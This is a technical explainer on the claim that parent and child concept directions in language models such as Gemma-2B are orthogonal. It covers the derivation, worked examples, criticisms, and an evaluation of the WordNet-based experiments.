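# Orthogonality of Parent and Child Concept Directions in Language Models

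## What is claimed about the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird"?

Large language models represent every word and stretch of text as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Some vectors stand for attributes, such as being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, June 2024) argues that the vector for "animal" is at a right angle to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that the same holds for any general concept and its more specific kinds. This proposed property is called hierarchical orthogonality. Park, Choe and colleagues derived it from a few assumptions and tested it on hundreds of categories in Google's Gemma-2B, and later in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. Critics replied that made-up categories show much the same pattern, because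 almost any two vectors in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

### How a model scores the next word

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of some 256,000 tokens and stores a vector of 2,048 numbers for each, the unembedding vector. From the text so far the model computes one further vector of the same length, the context embedding. The score of a candidate token is the dot product of the two: multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same at every other position, and add up the products. The softmax function then converts scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

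P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

Here λ(x) is the context embedding for the text x, γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y, and the sum runs over every token y′. The sum cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their scores. Raising both scores by the same amount does not change the ratio.

Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", so the dot product of two orthogonal vectors is zero.

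Orthogonality also matters for the model's behaviour. Adding a vector v to the context embedding changes the score of each token y by v · γ(y), where γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. The gap between the scores of two tokens y₀ and y₁ therefore changes by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). If v is orthogonal to γ(y₁) − γ(y₀), the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities does not change.

### What a concept vector is meant to do

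Many researchers hold that models encode concepts as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. An earlier paper by Park, Choe and Veitch made this precise for concepts with a natural contrast, such as male and female. "Animal" has no natural opposite, so the 2024 paper represents it with a vector that has a length as well as a direction. Adding this vector to a context embedding should make an animal word more likely as the next token, without changing the relative odds of two animal words or of two non-animal words.

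A talk that Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) gave on the paper, under the same title, illustrated the idea with the text "I have a" and four possible next words. With invented scores, and a vocabulary of only those four words, the effect of adding an "animal" vector looks like this:

| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | 9% | 1 | 3% |
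| car | 3 | 64% | 3 | 24% |
| tiger | 0 | 3% | 2 | 9% |
| dog | 2 | 24% | 4 | 64% |

Adding the vector raises the score of each animal word by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The total probability of an animal rises from 27% to 73%, but "dog" remains 7.4 times as likely as "tiger", and "car" 7.4 times as likely as "flower". Park and colleagues require the vector to raise the probability of an animal without changing such ratios. They derive that, given a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every animal word's vector must be the same positive number, and its dot product with every other word's vector must be zero. The concept vector can therefore also be used to detect animal words.

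These claims concern the vectors after whitening, a step that centres the unembedding vectors and rescales them so that they vary equally and without correlation in all directions. A matching change to the context embeddings leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues use whitening to obtain their causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that should put concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, at right angles.

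### The four statements

Park and colleagues take their hierarchy of concepts from WordNet, a dictionary for computer programs that groups English words into sets of synonyms, or synsets. WordNet links each noun synset to a more general one. Miller's *WordNet* (1995) gives the example of sugar maple, which links to maple, then tree, then plant. Here, a parent concept is one whose word list contains all the child's words, so "animal" is a parent of "mammal" because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal.

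The theorem has four parts.

- **(a)** The parent's vector is orthogonal to the child-minus-parent vector. "Animal" is orthogonal to "mammal minus animal".
- **(b)** The parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children. "Animal" is orthogonal to "bird minus mammal".
- **(c)** The difference between two parents is orthogonal to the difference between two children of one of them. "Animal minus plant" is orthogonal to "bird minus mammal".
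- **(d)** In a chain of three, parent minus grandparent is orthogonal to child minus parent. "Animal minus organism" is orthogonal to "mammal minus animal".

The main claim is statement (a), that the step from a parent concept to its child is at a right angle to the parent's vector. Statement (d) adds that each step down the tree is at a right angle to the step before it. Park and colleagues derive all four statements from the definition of a concept vector. In the theorem, all of these cosines are exactly zero. Measured cosines can only be close to zero, so any test needs a threshold for how close they must be and a baseline to compare them with.

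### A worked example

Three dimensions are enough to check (a) and (b) by hand. Let

animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0), bird = (2, 0, 1).

The vectors for mammal and bird both have animal's 2 in the first position, and each adds a 1 in a different position. For (a), mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with animal is 2×0 + 0×1 + 0×0 = 0. Bird minus animal is (0, 0, 1), and its dot product with animal is also 0. For (b), bird minus mammal is (0, −1, 1), and its dot product with animal is 2×0 + 0×(−1) + 0×1 = 0.

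The vectors for animal and mammal are far from orthogonal. Their dot product is 4 and their lengths are 2 and √5, so the cosine is about 0.89 and the angle about 27 degrees. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.8. Park and colleagues describe the three vectors as "strongly co-linear" and say their theory predicts a substantial cosine between mammal and bird. Readers most often go wrong by taking the concept vectors themselves to be orthogonal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a paper on tools for extracting concepts from models, paraphrases the result as parent and child concepts tending to "span orthogonal subspaces", and its formal definition requires a dot product of zero between any two concept directions on different levels of the hierarchy. Applied to the concept vectors, this requirement contradicts (a). If animal were orthogonal to both mammal and mammal minus animal, it would be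 orthogonal to their difference, which is animal, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to itself. The definition comes much closer to the theorem if its directions are the steps down the tree, such as mammal minus animal.

Statements (c) and (d) involve concepts above or beside animal, which need a fourth coordinate. We can append a 0 to each of the three existing vectors and set organism = (1, 0, 0, 1) and plant = (0, 0, 0, 2). Animal minus plant is then (2, 0, 0, −2), and its dot product with bird minus mammal, (0, −1, 1, 0), is zero, as (c) requires. Animal minus organism is (1, 0, 0, −1), which is orthogonal to mammal minus animal, (0, 1, 0, 0), as (d) requires. Statement (a) also holds one level up, since the dot product of organism with animal minus organism is 1 − 1 = 0.

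The example also shows why a concept vector needs the right length. Stretching animal from (2, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0) keeps its direction but changes mammal minus animal to (−1, 1, 0). The dot product of that difference with animal is then −3, and the cosine drops from 0 to −0.71. A test of statement (a) therefore depends on the estimated lengths as well as the directions, so a method that gets every direction right can still fail it.

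### What would follow if the claim held

One use is steering, which means changing a model's output by adding vectors to its internal state. Adding "animal minus plant" to a context embedding should make the next word more likely to be an animal and less likely to be a plant, without changing the relative probabilities of mammals and birds. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, also describe the reverse, that steering between bird and fish should leave the probability of an animal unchanged. The formal definition does not guarantee this, because it only requires steering to leave unchanged the concepts that are lower in the tree than the steered concept or independent of it. An exact "bird minus fish" vector would raise the score of every bird, lower that of every fish and not change that of "oak", so the total probability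 of an animal could still shift.

The other use is separating concepts. Interpretability researchers often train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches something a person would recognise. If a dictionary has separate entries for animal, mammal and bird, their vectors point in similar directions and are hard to tell apart. Park and colleagues suggest storing animal, mammal minus animal, and bird minus animal instead, which should separate cleanly.

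Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), including Park and Veitch from the original paper, built such a dictionary in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. It represents "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and a refinement that means "corgi, given that it is a dog", and the program looks for refinements only where the general entry is already active. They trained it on a billion internal vectors from Gemma 2-2B, a later model in the same family, and it reconstructed those vectors better than a standard sparse autoencoder. This is decent evidence that storing concepts as a general part plus a refinement is efficient, but better reconstruction does not require the two parts to be at right angles. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes a related autoencoder that picks one dictionary entry, subtracts its contribution and searches the remainder, which is by construction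 orthogonal to the entry removed.

### Chronology

- **June 2024.** Park and colleagues post the preprint, with tests on Gemma-2B. It wins first prize at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how models compute what they compute) at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning.
- **September 2024.** *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same shapes for emotion words and for lists of random words.
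- **October 2024.** Park and colleagues post a revised version with control experiments. In a reply under the LessWrong post, Park agrees that the original lacked sufficient baselines.
- **December 2024.** Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, extend the critique with a mathematical argument that the pattern is trivial in high dimensions.
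- **April 2025.** Both sides appear at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Singapore, Park and colleagues with a talk and the critics with a poster.
- **May 2026.** Nava and Wyart trace the approximate pattern to how often words occur near one another in text.

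## Why should a hierarchy of concepts produce right angles?

Park and colleagues derive the four statements from a way of measuring angles that reflects the meanings of words, and from a definition that limits what a concept vector may change. The derivation is short, but one step does not follow from the definition alone. It also assumes that exact concept vectors exist.

### Measuring angles by meaning

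An inner product assigns a number to every pair of vectors, and these numbers determine lengths and angles. The dot product is the most familiar example, but nothing in a language model's training favours it. If every unembedding vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix T, and every context embedding by the inverse of T's transpose, every score λ(x) · γ(y) stays the same. The model therefore makes the same predictions, but the angles between the unembedding vectors can change. Training depends on the vectors only through the predictions, so it does not favour one set of angles over another.

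In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed using the meanings of concepts to determine which concept directions should be orthogonal. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of gender with English or French, so male/female and English/French are causally separable. English/French and English/Russian are not, because a French word is neither English nor Russian.

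If "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences between unembedding vectors point the same way, that shared direction is the direction of male/female. A causal inner product is any inner product under which the directions of every pair of causally separable concepts are at right angles.

This choice also lets the same direction be used to read a concept and to change it. The reading direction for gender, "queen" minus "king", is used to detect gender in a word. Changing the gender of the next word takes a steering direction, such as the difference between the context embeddings of "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England,". Park, Choe and Veitch prove that the steering direction has a positive dot product with "queen" minus "king" and a zero dot product with the direction of every causally separable concept. If there are enough separable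 concepts to span the space, only one direction meets these conditions. Under a causal inner product, the reading direction also meets them, so the two directions are the same.

The causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product in suitable coordinates, which Park and colleagues estimate by whitening. In these coordinates, g(y) is the unembedding vector of the word y.

### What the vector for "animal" may not change

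Park and colleagues call a child concept subordinate to its parent when the child's word list is part of the parent's list. Contrasts can be subordinate too. Dog versus cat is subordinate to "mammal" because both lists lie inside the mammal list, and parrot versus eagle is subordinate to the three-way concept mammal/bird/fish because both lists lie inside "bird". Dog versus eagle is not subordinate to bird versus mammal, because the dog list lies inside "mammal" and the eagle list inside "bird". The definition doesn't depend on meaning, so any list contained in another counts.

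Definition 3 of the 2024 paper then states what makes a vector v the representation of a concept such as "animal". For every context embedding and every positive number α, adding α times v must

1. raise the probability of the concept, and
2. leave unchanged every concept that is subordinate to it or causally separable from it.

For a contrast between child concepts, such as mammal versus bird, "unchanged" has to refer to the odds of one against the other, since raising the probability of "animal" normally raises both.

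The 2023 definition required that adding a concept's vector not change causally separable concepts, but it placed no such requirement on subordinate ones. Park and colleagues added that requirement because a vector that made animals more likely and also favoured mammals over birds would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the newer framework no longer needs matched pairs like king and queen but still needs causal separability. They add that its theory covers only the model's last layer, since the proofs rely on the softmax formula.

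### Every animal word gets the same dot product

Theorem 4 turns the definition into a statement about individual words. Suppose v meets Definition 3 for "animal". Adding v to a context embedding multiplies the odds of a word y₁ against a word y₀ by exp(v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))).

The words "dog" and "owl" each form a one-word list inside the animal list, so dog versus owl is a subordinate contrast, and its odds must not change. The exponent must therefore be zero, which means v · g(dog) = v · g(owl). The same holds for any two animal words, so all animal words have the same dot product with v.

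"Car" and "flower" both lie on the "not an animal" side of the concept, so their contrast is subordinate as well, and v · g(car) = v · g(flower). All non-animal words therefore share a dot product with v too, which we can call k. The animal words' shared value must be larger than k, because adding v makes animals more likely. We can write that value as k + h, with h positive.

We can remove k by shifting the origin. Subtracting one fixed vector from every unembedding vector does not change the probabilities, so we can subtract a vector whose dot product with v is k. Non-animal words then have a dot product of 0 with v, and animal words have a dot product of h. Other concepts have their own values of k, and a single shift has to remove them all. If the model has as many linearly independent concept vectors as dimensions (none of them a weighted sum of the others), exactly one shift does this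 for that set, and Park and colleagues use the resulting origin as the canonical one.

The theorem also sets the length of the concept vector. Definition 3 leaves the length open, since any positive multiple of v satisfies the definition. Park and colleagues start from a v of length 1 and stretch it to length h, which gives a vector a. For every animal word, a · g(y) is then h², which is also a · a, the squared length of a. Geometrically, this means that the vectors for "dog", "owl" and every other animal word, though different, all have the same projection onto the line through a, and that projection is a itself.

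### From equal dot products to right angles

Let a, m and b be the concept vectors for animal, mammal and bird. Theorem 4 gives these dot products with three sample words:

| Word | with a | with m | with m − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | a·a | m·m | m·m − a·a |
| owl | a·a | 0 | −a·a |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding m − a to a context embedding raises every mammal word relative to every other animal word, and it does not affect the odds between two mammals, between two other animals, or between two non-animals. Park and colleagues conclude that m − a is the vector for the contrast between mammals and all other animals. Both sides of that contrast are animals, so it is subordinate to "animal", and by Definition 3 adding a cannot change it. They then use the fact that, under the causal inner product, a vector that does not change a concept is at a right angle to that concept's vector. Hence a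 · (m − a) = 0, which is statement (a). Rewriting this as a · m = a · a makes the remaining statements easy to check.

For (b), applying the same result to birds gives a·b = a·a. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a · (b − m) = 0.

Statement (c) is (a − q) · (b − m) = 0, where q is the vector for plant. Statement (b) gives a · (b − m) = 0. Mammals and birds are both in the "not a plant" list, so bird versus mammal is subordinate to plant/not-plant. The argument used for (a) then gives q · (b − m) = 0. This step assumes that no word names both a plant and an animal.

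For (d), let o be the vector for organism and apply (a) three times, to get a·m = a·a, o·a = o·o and o·m = o·o. The product (a − o) · (m − a) expands to a·m − a·a − o·m + o·a, and the terms cancel in pairs. Park and colleagues instead prove (d) with Pythagoras's theorem. Their proof also shows that the squared length of the mammal vector is the squared length of the organism vector plus the squared lengths of the two steps in between, so a more specific concept always has a longer vector.

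### How much the definition already contains

One can fairly object that the definition already assumes the conclusion. Definition 3 stipulates that moving towards "animal" does not affect the choice among kinds of animal, and statement (a) expresses much the same thing as an angle. Nava and Wyart make this point when they describe the framework as postulating ideal concept vectors, from which exact right angles follow. Any measured departure then looks like noise around the ideal. Theorem 8, which contains the four statements, does add to the definition the common dot product, the natural length and the right angles between successive steps, but it assumes that all the vectors exist.

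Definition 3 directly gives a · (g(dog) − g(owl)) = 0, a fact about the difference between two word vectors. Statement (a) concerns m − a, which is the difference between two concept vectors. For male/female, the two kinds of difference point the same way, by the 2023 theorem. But "dog" and "owl" differ in far more than being a mammal, so their difference need not be parallel to m − a, and a could be at a right angle to the first without being at a right angle to the second. The definition of a causal inner product does not supply the missing step, since it constrains only causally separable concepts. "Animal" and "mammal versus other animal" are not separable, because a car is on neither side of the second contrast. The proof extends the property of the causal inner product to subordinate concepts without a separate argument.

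A model with three words and two dimensions shows that the extension matters. Let

dog = (1, 1), owl = (1, 0), car = (0, 0).

The vector a = (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with both animals and 0 with the car, and its squared length is 1, so it meets every requirement for "animal". The vector m = (0, 1) likewise meets every requirement for "mammal". But m − a = (−1, 1) has a dot product of −1 with a, and the angle between them is 135 degrees.

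We can now replace every word vector (x, y) by (x − y, y) and adjust the context embeddings to match, without changing the model's predictions. Dog becomes (0, 1), owl becomes (1, 0), and car stays at the origin. The animal vector is now (½, ½) and the mammal vector is (0, 1). Their difference, (−½, ½), is at a right angle to the animal vector. The old and new coordinates both satisfy Definition 3 and describe the same model, but only the new ones give the right angle. The result therefore depends on the choice of inner product as much as on the definition of a concept vector.

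### How many exact vectors can a model hold?

An exact concept vector in Gemma-2B must have one prescribed dot product with every token on its word list and another with every token off it. These are about 256,000 conditions on a vector with 2,048 components, and for most word lists no vector can meet them all.

A word list can be written as a column of 256,000 entries, with a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token. The list has an exact vector only if this column, up to scale, is the column of dot products between some vector and all the tokens. The columns of dot products that vectors can produce form a space of at most 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 linearly independent word lists can have exact vectors. If each of a parent's words belongs to exactly one of its children, the parent does not count towards this limit, because its column is the sum of the children's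 columns.

A space of 2,048 dimensions also contains at most 2 to the power 2,048 columns of zeros and ones, since 2,048 well-chosen entries determine all the others. Exact vectors therefore exist for only a tiny fraction of the 2 to the power 256,000 possible word lists, and it would be remarkable if the lists people find meaningful were among them by chance.

The opposite extreme is a model with as many dimensions as tokens. Golechha and colleagues work through a case with six of each. They call the letters a, b and c "bleggs" and the letters d, e and f "rubes", and they divide the bleggs into a "lant", a "nant" and a "blip". They treat the six whitened word vectors as mutually perpendicular. Blegg's concept vector is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), lant's is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and lant minus blegg is at an exact right angle to blegg. Any other made-up hierarchy over the six letters also gives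 right angles, so we would learn nothing about such a model by finding them. Gemma-2B has 125 tokens for every dimension, so it is far from this case where exact vectors are concerned.

Approximate vectors are far easier to obtain. Golechha and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result in geometry, to show that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a mathematical study of a model's intermediate layers, shows that the number of features a layer can hold may be exponential in its number of neurons, even if the next layer has to recover them linearly. Park and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce exact vectors and expect only approximate ones. If the vectors are approximate, the limit of 2,048 is not an obstacle, but the exact zeros of Theorem 8 no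 longer follow.

### A second route through nested lists

One can also derive the near-right angle between a parent and the step to its child without using causal separability or the disputed extension. This derivation assumes that exact vectors exist and that the space is whitened.

Whitening makes the coordinates of the vectors g(y) uncorrelated, each with variance 1, when all tokens in the vocabulary are weighted equally. So for any two vectors u and v, the covariance of u · g(y) and v · g(y) across the vocabulary equals u · v. Covariance is the average product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. Exact concept vectors have known dot products with every token's vector g(y), so we can compute these covariances by counting words.

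Let p(animal) be the share of the vocabulary on the animal list. The quantity a · g(y) equals a·a on that share of the tokens and 0 elsewhere, so its variance is (a·a)² × p(animal) × (1 − p(animal)). Whitening makes this variance equal to a·a, and therefore

a·a = 1 / [p(animal) × (1 − p(animal))].

The same formula holds for m·m with p(mammal). For the covariance of the two, note that every mammal word is also an animal word, so both quantities are non-zero on the mammal list and nowhere else. This gives

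a·m = (a·a) × (m·m) × p(mammal) × (1 − p(animal)).

Dividing by a·a and inserting the value of m·m leaves

**(a·m) / (a·a) = (1 − p(animal)) / (1 − p(mammal)).**

Statement (a) requires this ratio to be 1. With 1,000 animal words and 300 mammal words in a vocabulary of 256,000, the ratio is about 0.997, and the angle between a and m − a is about 90.1 degrees. This calculation uses only the sizes of the lists and the fact that every mammal word is also an animal word.

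In a vocabulary of just "dog", "owl" and "car", two thirds of the words are animals and one third are mammals, so the ratio is ½ and the angle is 120 degrees. If 98 other words replace "car", the angle falls to 90.6 degrees. Parent and step are nearly perpendicular because almost all of the vocabulary lies outside both lists.

The calculation also implies that the exact vectors for siblings with no words in common, such as mammals and birds, have a slightly negative dot product. For lists of 300 and 200 words the cosine is about −0.001, which is a right angle for practical purposes. Siblings need not have the substantial cosine that Park and colleagues expect from the shared animal vector, because the parts left after subtracting that vector can point in partly opposite directions and cancel what the two share. The earlier worked example, where mammal and bird had a cosine of 0.8, did not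 use whitened coordinates. The sibling vectors that Park and colleagues estimated in Gemma-2B are visibly similar, so they cannot all be exact, because a "bird" vector similar to the "mammal" vector must give many mammals a score above zero.

For a short list to have an exact vector, its words must also have longer vectors than average. By the formula for a·a, the exact vector of a list of n words has a squared length of about 256,000 / n. That vector is the projection of every word on the list, so each word's own vector must be at least as long. The average squared length of a whitened token in Gemma-2B is 2,048, since each of its 2,048 coordinates has variance 1. The words must therefore have longer vectors than the average token if the list has fewer than about 125 words, and for a list of 50 words their squared length must be at least 2.5 times the average.

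For approximate vectors, even small errors on words outside the list matter, because there are so many of these words. If there are 1,000 animal words, and the dot products of the non-animal words scatter around zero by only a sixteenth of the value that animal words have, that scatter contributes as much to the variance as the animal words do. The angle between parent and step then also depends on whether the errors of the two concept vectors are correlated, which the definitions do not determine. Experiments are needed to determine whether Gemma-2B has vectors close enough to the ideal for the categories of WordNet.

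## What did the tests on WordNet measure and find?

Park and colleagues searched for such vectors in Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that Google trained on three trillion tokens. Their analysis uses only the model's 256,000 unembedding vectors, each with 2,048 entries. They built a word list for each concept and computed a concept vector from it. They then tested the concept vectors on words left out of the estimates, added some of the vectors to context embeddings, compared the vectors of neighbouring concepts, and measured the angles described in the theorem. Their code is public.

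### Building the word lists

The first step is whitening, which replaces each unembedding vector γ(y) by

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

E[γ] is the average of all the unembedding vectors, and Cov(γ) is the 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of their variances and covariances. Every token has equal weight in both, so a fragment of a rare foreign word counts as much as "the". The average replaces the canonical origin of Theorem 4, which nobody can compute without exact concept vectors. Park and colleagues consider this reasonable because subtracting the average brings a random token's projection onto any direction close to zero, and the theorem requires a projection of zero for words that are not on a concept's list.

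The word lists come from WordNet, in four steps.

1. Take a synset, such as mammal.n.01 (the first noun meaning of "mammal"), and collect the words of every synset below it. "Dog" therefore goes on the mammal list and also on the animal list.
2. Add the plurals of nouns, the tenses of verbs, and the capitalised and lower-case versions of every word.
3. Keep the forms that Gemma stores as a single token beginning with a space, which is the kind of token the model produces for a whole word inside a sentence.
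4. Drop the synset if fewer than 50 tokens remain.

This leaves 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. One noun can supply four tokens ("dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs"), so a list that meets the minimum of 50 tokens may hold as few as 13 different nouns.

Park and colleagues also merge a parent with its child if it has only one. Otherwise, the lists of parent and child could be almost the same, and the child-minus-parent vector would be small and mostly noise. WordNet is also not a true tree, since a synset can have several parents. For example, "dog" is listed under both canines and domestic animals. When this happens, Park and colleagues use one of the parents and give no rule for the choice. Nava and Wyart, who needed a proper tree, choose parents so that each node lies as far as possible from the root.

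The filtered hierarchy can differ from an everyday classification. Below "animal" it has 14 synsets, including chordate, invertebrate, aquatic vertebrate, passerine, young and odd-toed ungulate, but not insect. It also lacks vertebrate, which WordNet places between chordate and mammal, presumably because vertebrate was the only child of chordate to pass the filter.

Words with several meanings also complicate the tests. "Crane" is both a bird and a machine, so it belongs on two unrelated lists, but the model stores only one unembedding vector for it. Nava and Wyart keep only candidate words that have a single sense. Park and colleagues describe no such filter, so some of the scatter in their results may come from ambiguous words rather than from the model.

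### From a list to a vector

The simplest way to turn a word list into a concept vector is to average the whitened vectors of its words. This is the mean estimate. Park and colleagues prefer an estimate based on linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two groups. Write m for the average of the list's vectors and C for their covariance matrix, which records how the words on the list differ from one another. The estimate is then

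u = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖ and v = (u · m) u

where the double bars stand for length. The first formula gives a direction u of length 1. Multiplying m by the inverse of C shrinks the parts of the average that lie along directions in which the words disagree, and so favours directions in which they agree. The second formula sets the length of the concept vector v, which ends at the point where the average word projects onto u. Ordinary LDA would also need the average and the covariance of the other group, here the rest of the vocabulary. Whitening has already put that average near the origin and made the spread about equal in all directions, so the formula can leave both out.

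C has no inverse because the word lists are short and the space is large. Fifty vectors differ from their average in at most 49 independent directions, so the measured variance is exactly zero in at least 1,999 others. Park and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix but leaves out the directions with zero variance. The method is meant to find directions in which the words have the same value, and the pseudo-inverse alone would discard them.

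Shrinkage fixes this by mixing C with a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives every direction at least a little variance. Park and colleagues set the proportions of the mixture from the data, using a formula by Ledoit and Wolf (2004).

A made-up example with two words, (2, 3) and (2, −1), shows the effect. The words agree on the first coordinate and disagree on the second, so a good concept vector should point along the first. The last two columns give each word's projection onto the vector, divided by the vector's length. Both values should be 1.

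| Estimate | Concept vector | Projection of (2, 3) | Projection of (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2, 1) | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| LDA without shrinkage | (0, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| LDA with 10% shrinkage | (2.02, 0.05) | 1.03 | 0.97 |

With 100% shrinkage, C would become a multiple of the identity matrix and the LDA estimate would equal the mean estimate. Park and colleagues describe the two estimates as similar in practice. They chose LDA because projections onto the mean estimate vary more, both for the words used in the estimate and for words left out of it.

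### Do the vectors recognise words they were not built from?

For each noun synset, Park and colleagues drew 70% of the word list at random, estimated the concept vector v from those tokens, and projected the remaining 30% onto it. They report the ratio (v · g(y)) / (v · v). Under Theorem 4, this ratio should be 1 for every word on the list and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Across the noun hierarchy, the ratio averages near 1 for held-out words and near 0 for random words. The paper plots the mean and standard deviation for each synset but gives no overall number.

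As a control, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis after randomly reassigning the model's unembedding vectors to words, leaving the word lists unchanged. The held-out words then scored near 0, as random words do. Unlike a vector built from 70% of the birds, a vector built from 70% of an arbitrary list carries no information about the other 30%.

Only the held-out words provide this evidence, because the method determines the other averages in the plot. The length of v makes the words used in the estimate average exactly 1, and centring makes the whole vocabulary average exactly 0 on any vector. Whitening gives the projections of all tokens onto a direction of length 1 a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio for random words has a standard deviation of 1 divided by the length of v. A longer concept vector therefore separates its words from the vocabulary more clearly.

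How much an average near 1 tells us depends on the length of the list. Suppose that the words on a list share a common component that makes up a fraction s of each word's squared length, and are otherwise unrelated. If the mean estimate uses n of them, the expected ratio for a held-out word is

s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With 35 words in the estimate, a ratio of 0.9 requires s to be about 20%. With 700 words, 1.3% is enough, because averaging cancels nearly everything the words do not share. A broad category such as "animal" can therefore score 0.9 even if its words have only a small component in common. Theorem 4 is much stricter, because it requires the ratio to be 1 for each word separately.

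Another weakness is that Park and colleagues split tokens rather than nouns, so "dog" can help build the vector while "Dogs" serves as a test word. If a noun has four tokens on the list, a held-out token has a 97% chance that at least one of the other three went into the estimate. Forms of the same noun probably have similar vectors, which would raise the held-out scores even if the vectors for different nouns, such as "dog" and "horse", had nothing in common. The shuffled control cannot rule this out, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between "dog" and "Dogs". Keeping all forms of a noun on the same side of the split would rule it out.

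The comparison with random words is also easy to pass. Most of the 256,000 tokens are not English nouns, so a vector that detected only English nouns would still give held-out bird words a score near 1 and random tokens a score near 0. To show that the "bird" vector is specific to birds, one would have to project words for mammals and fish onto it and find scores near 0. The comparison of sibling concepts, described below, suggests that these words score well above 0.

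### Adding a vector to the context embedding

Definition 3 is about how a vector changes the model's predictions, and Park and colleagues tested this for three contrasts. For plant versus animal, they subtracted the plant vector from the animal vector, scaled the difference to length 1 and added it to the context embedding. For every pair of one plant word and one animal word, they computed the change in the log odds between the two words. They did the same for pairs of one mammal and one reptile, whose odds should not change because both are animals.

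The change in the log odds of y₁ against y₀ is u · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), where u is the added vector. It does not depend on the text, so one can compute it without running the model. The table gives the average change over all pairs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Vector added | Change for its own word pairs | Child contrast | Change for child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
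| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, and a change of 14.42 multiplies them by about 1.8 million. The largest average change for a child contrast, crystal versus food, multiplies the odds by less than 1.5.

The standard deviations support the theory less well. Definition 3 requires the odds of each mammal against each reptile to stay the same, and the average change can be zero even when individual odds change a lot in both directions. The standard deviations for the child pairs are between 1.14 and 1.54, about as large as for random tokens. In whitened coordinates, the projections of two random tokens onto any direction of length 1 differ by 0 ± 1.41, since each projection has a variance of 1 and the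 variances add. Adding "animal" therefore favours neither mammals nor reptiles as a group, but it typically changes the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by a factor of about three. The neutrality that the definition requires holds only between groups, though the vector does roughly what it should, since these changes are small compared with its effect on the odds of animals against plants.

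The changes for the vectors' own word pairs are hard to interpret without a baseline, because Park and colleagues measured them on the same words they had used to compute the vectors. A vector fitted to a list will give higher values to the words on that list even if the list is arbitrary. The averages of two arbitrary lists of n tokens each are about √(4,096/n) apart, so no vector of length 1 can produce a larger average change. Exact concept vectors would give a change of about √(512,000/n), by the formula for a·a that we derived by counting nested lists.

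With 1,000 words on each list, arbitrary lists would give about 2 and exact vectors about 23. The measured value for plants and animals, 5.13, would lie between these, closer to the arbitrary lists. Park and colleagues do not state how long the lists are, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Arbitrary lists of 50 tokens, the shortest that pass the filter, would give about 9. The other two contrasts exceed even 9, so their words must have something in common, unless they have unusually long vectors.

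Park and colleagues do not report a held-out or shuffled version of this table, either of which would have settled the matter. They also do not say how they chose the three contrasts from the many in the hierarchy. The numbers above refer to whitened coordinates, so to use such a vector for steering, one has to multiply it by the whitening matrix before adding it to the model's own context embedding.

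### Neighbours in the tree have similar vectors

Park and colleagues expect siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" to have similar vectors. They tested this on the whole noun hierarchy with two heatmaps, grids with one row and one column per synset. The first shows how close two synsets are in WordNet, calculated as 1/(1 + the number of links between them). A parent and its child get ½, and two siblings get ⅓. The second shows the cosine between the two synsets' concept vectors.

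The two grids look similar, with blocks of high cosines where WordNet has families of related concepts. An enlarged version for "animal" and the 14 synsets below it shows the same similarity. Park and colleagues judge the match by eye and give no correlation between the grids.

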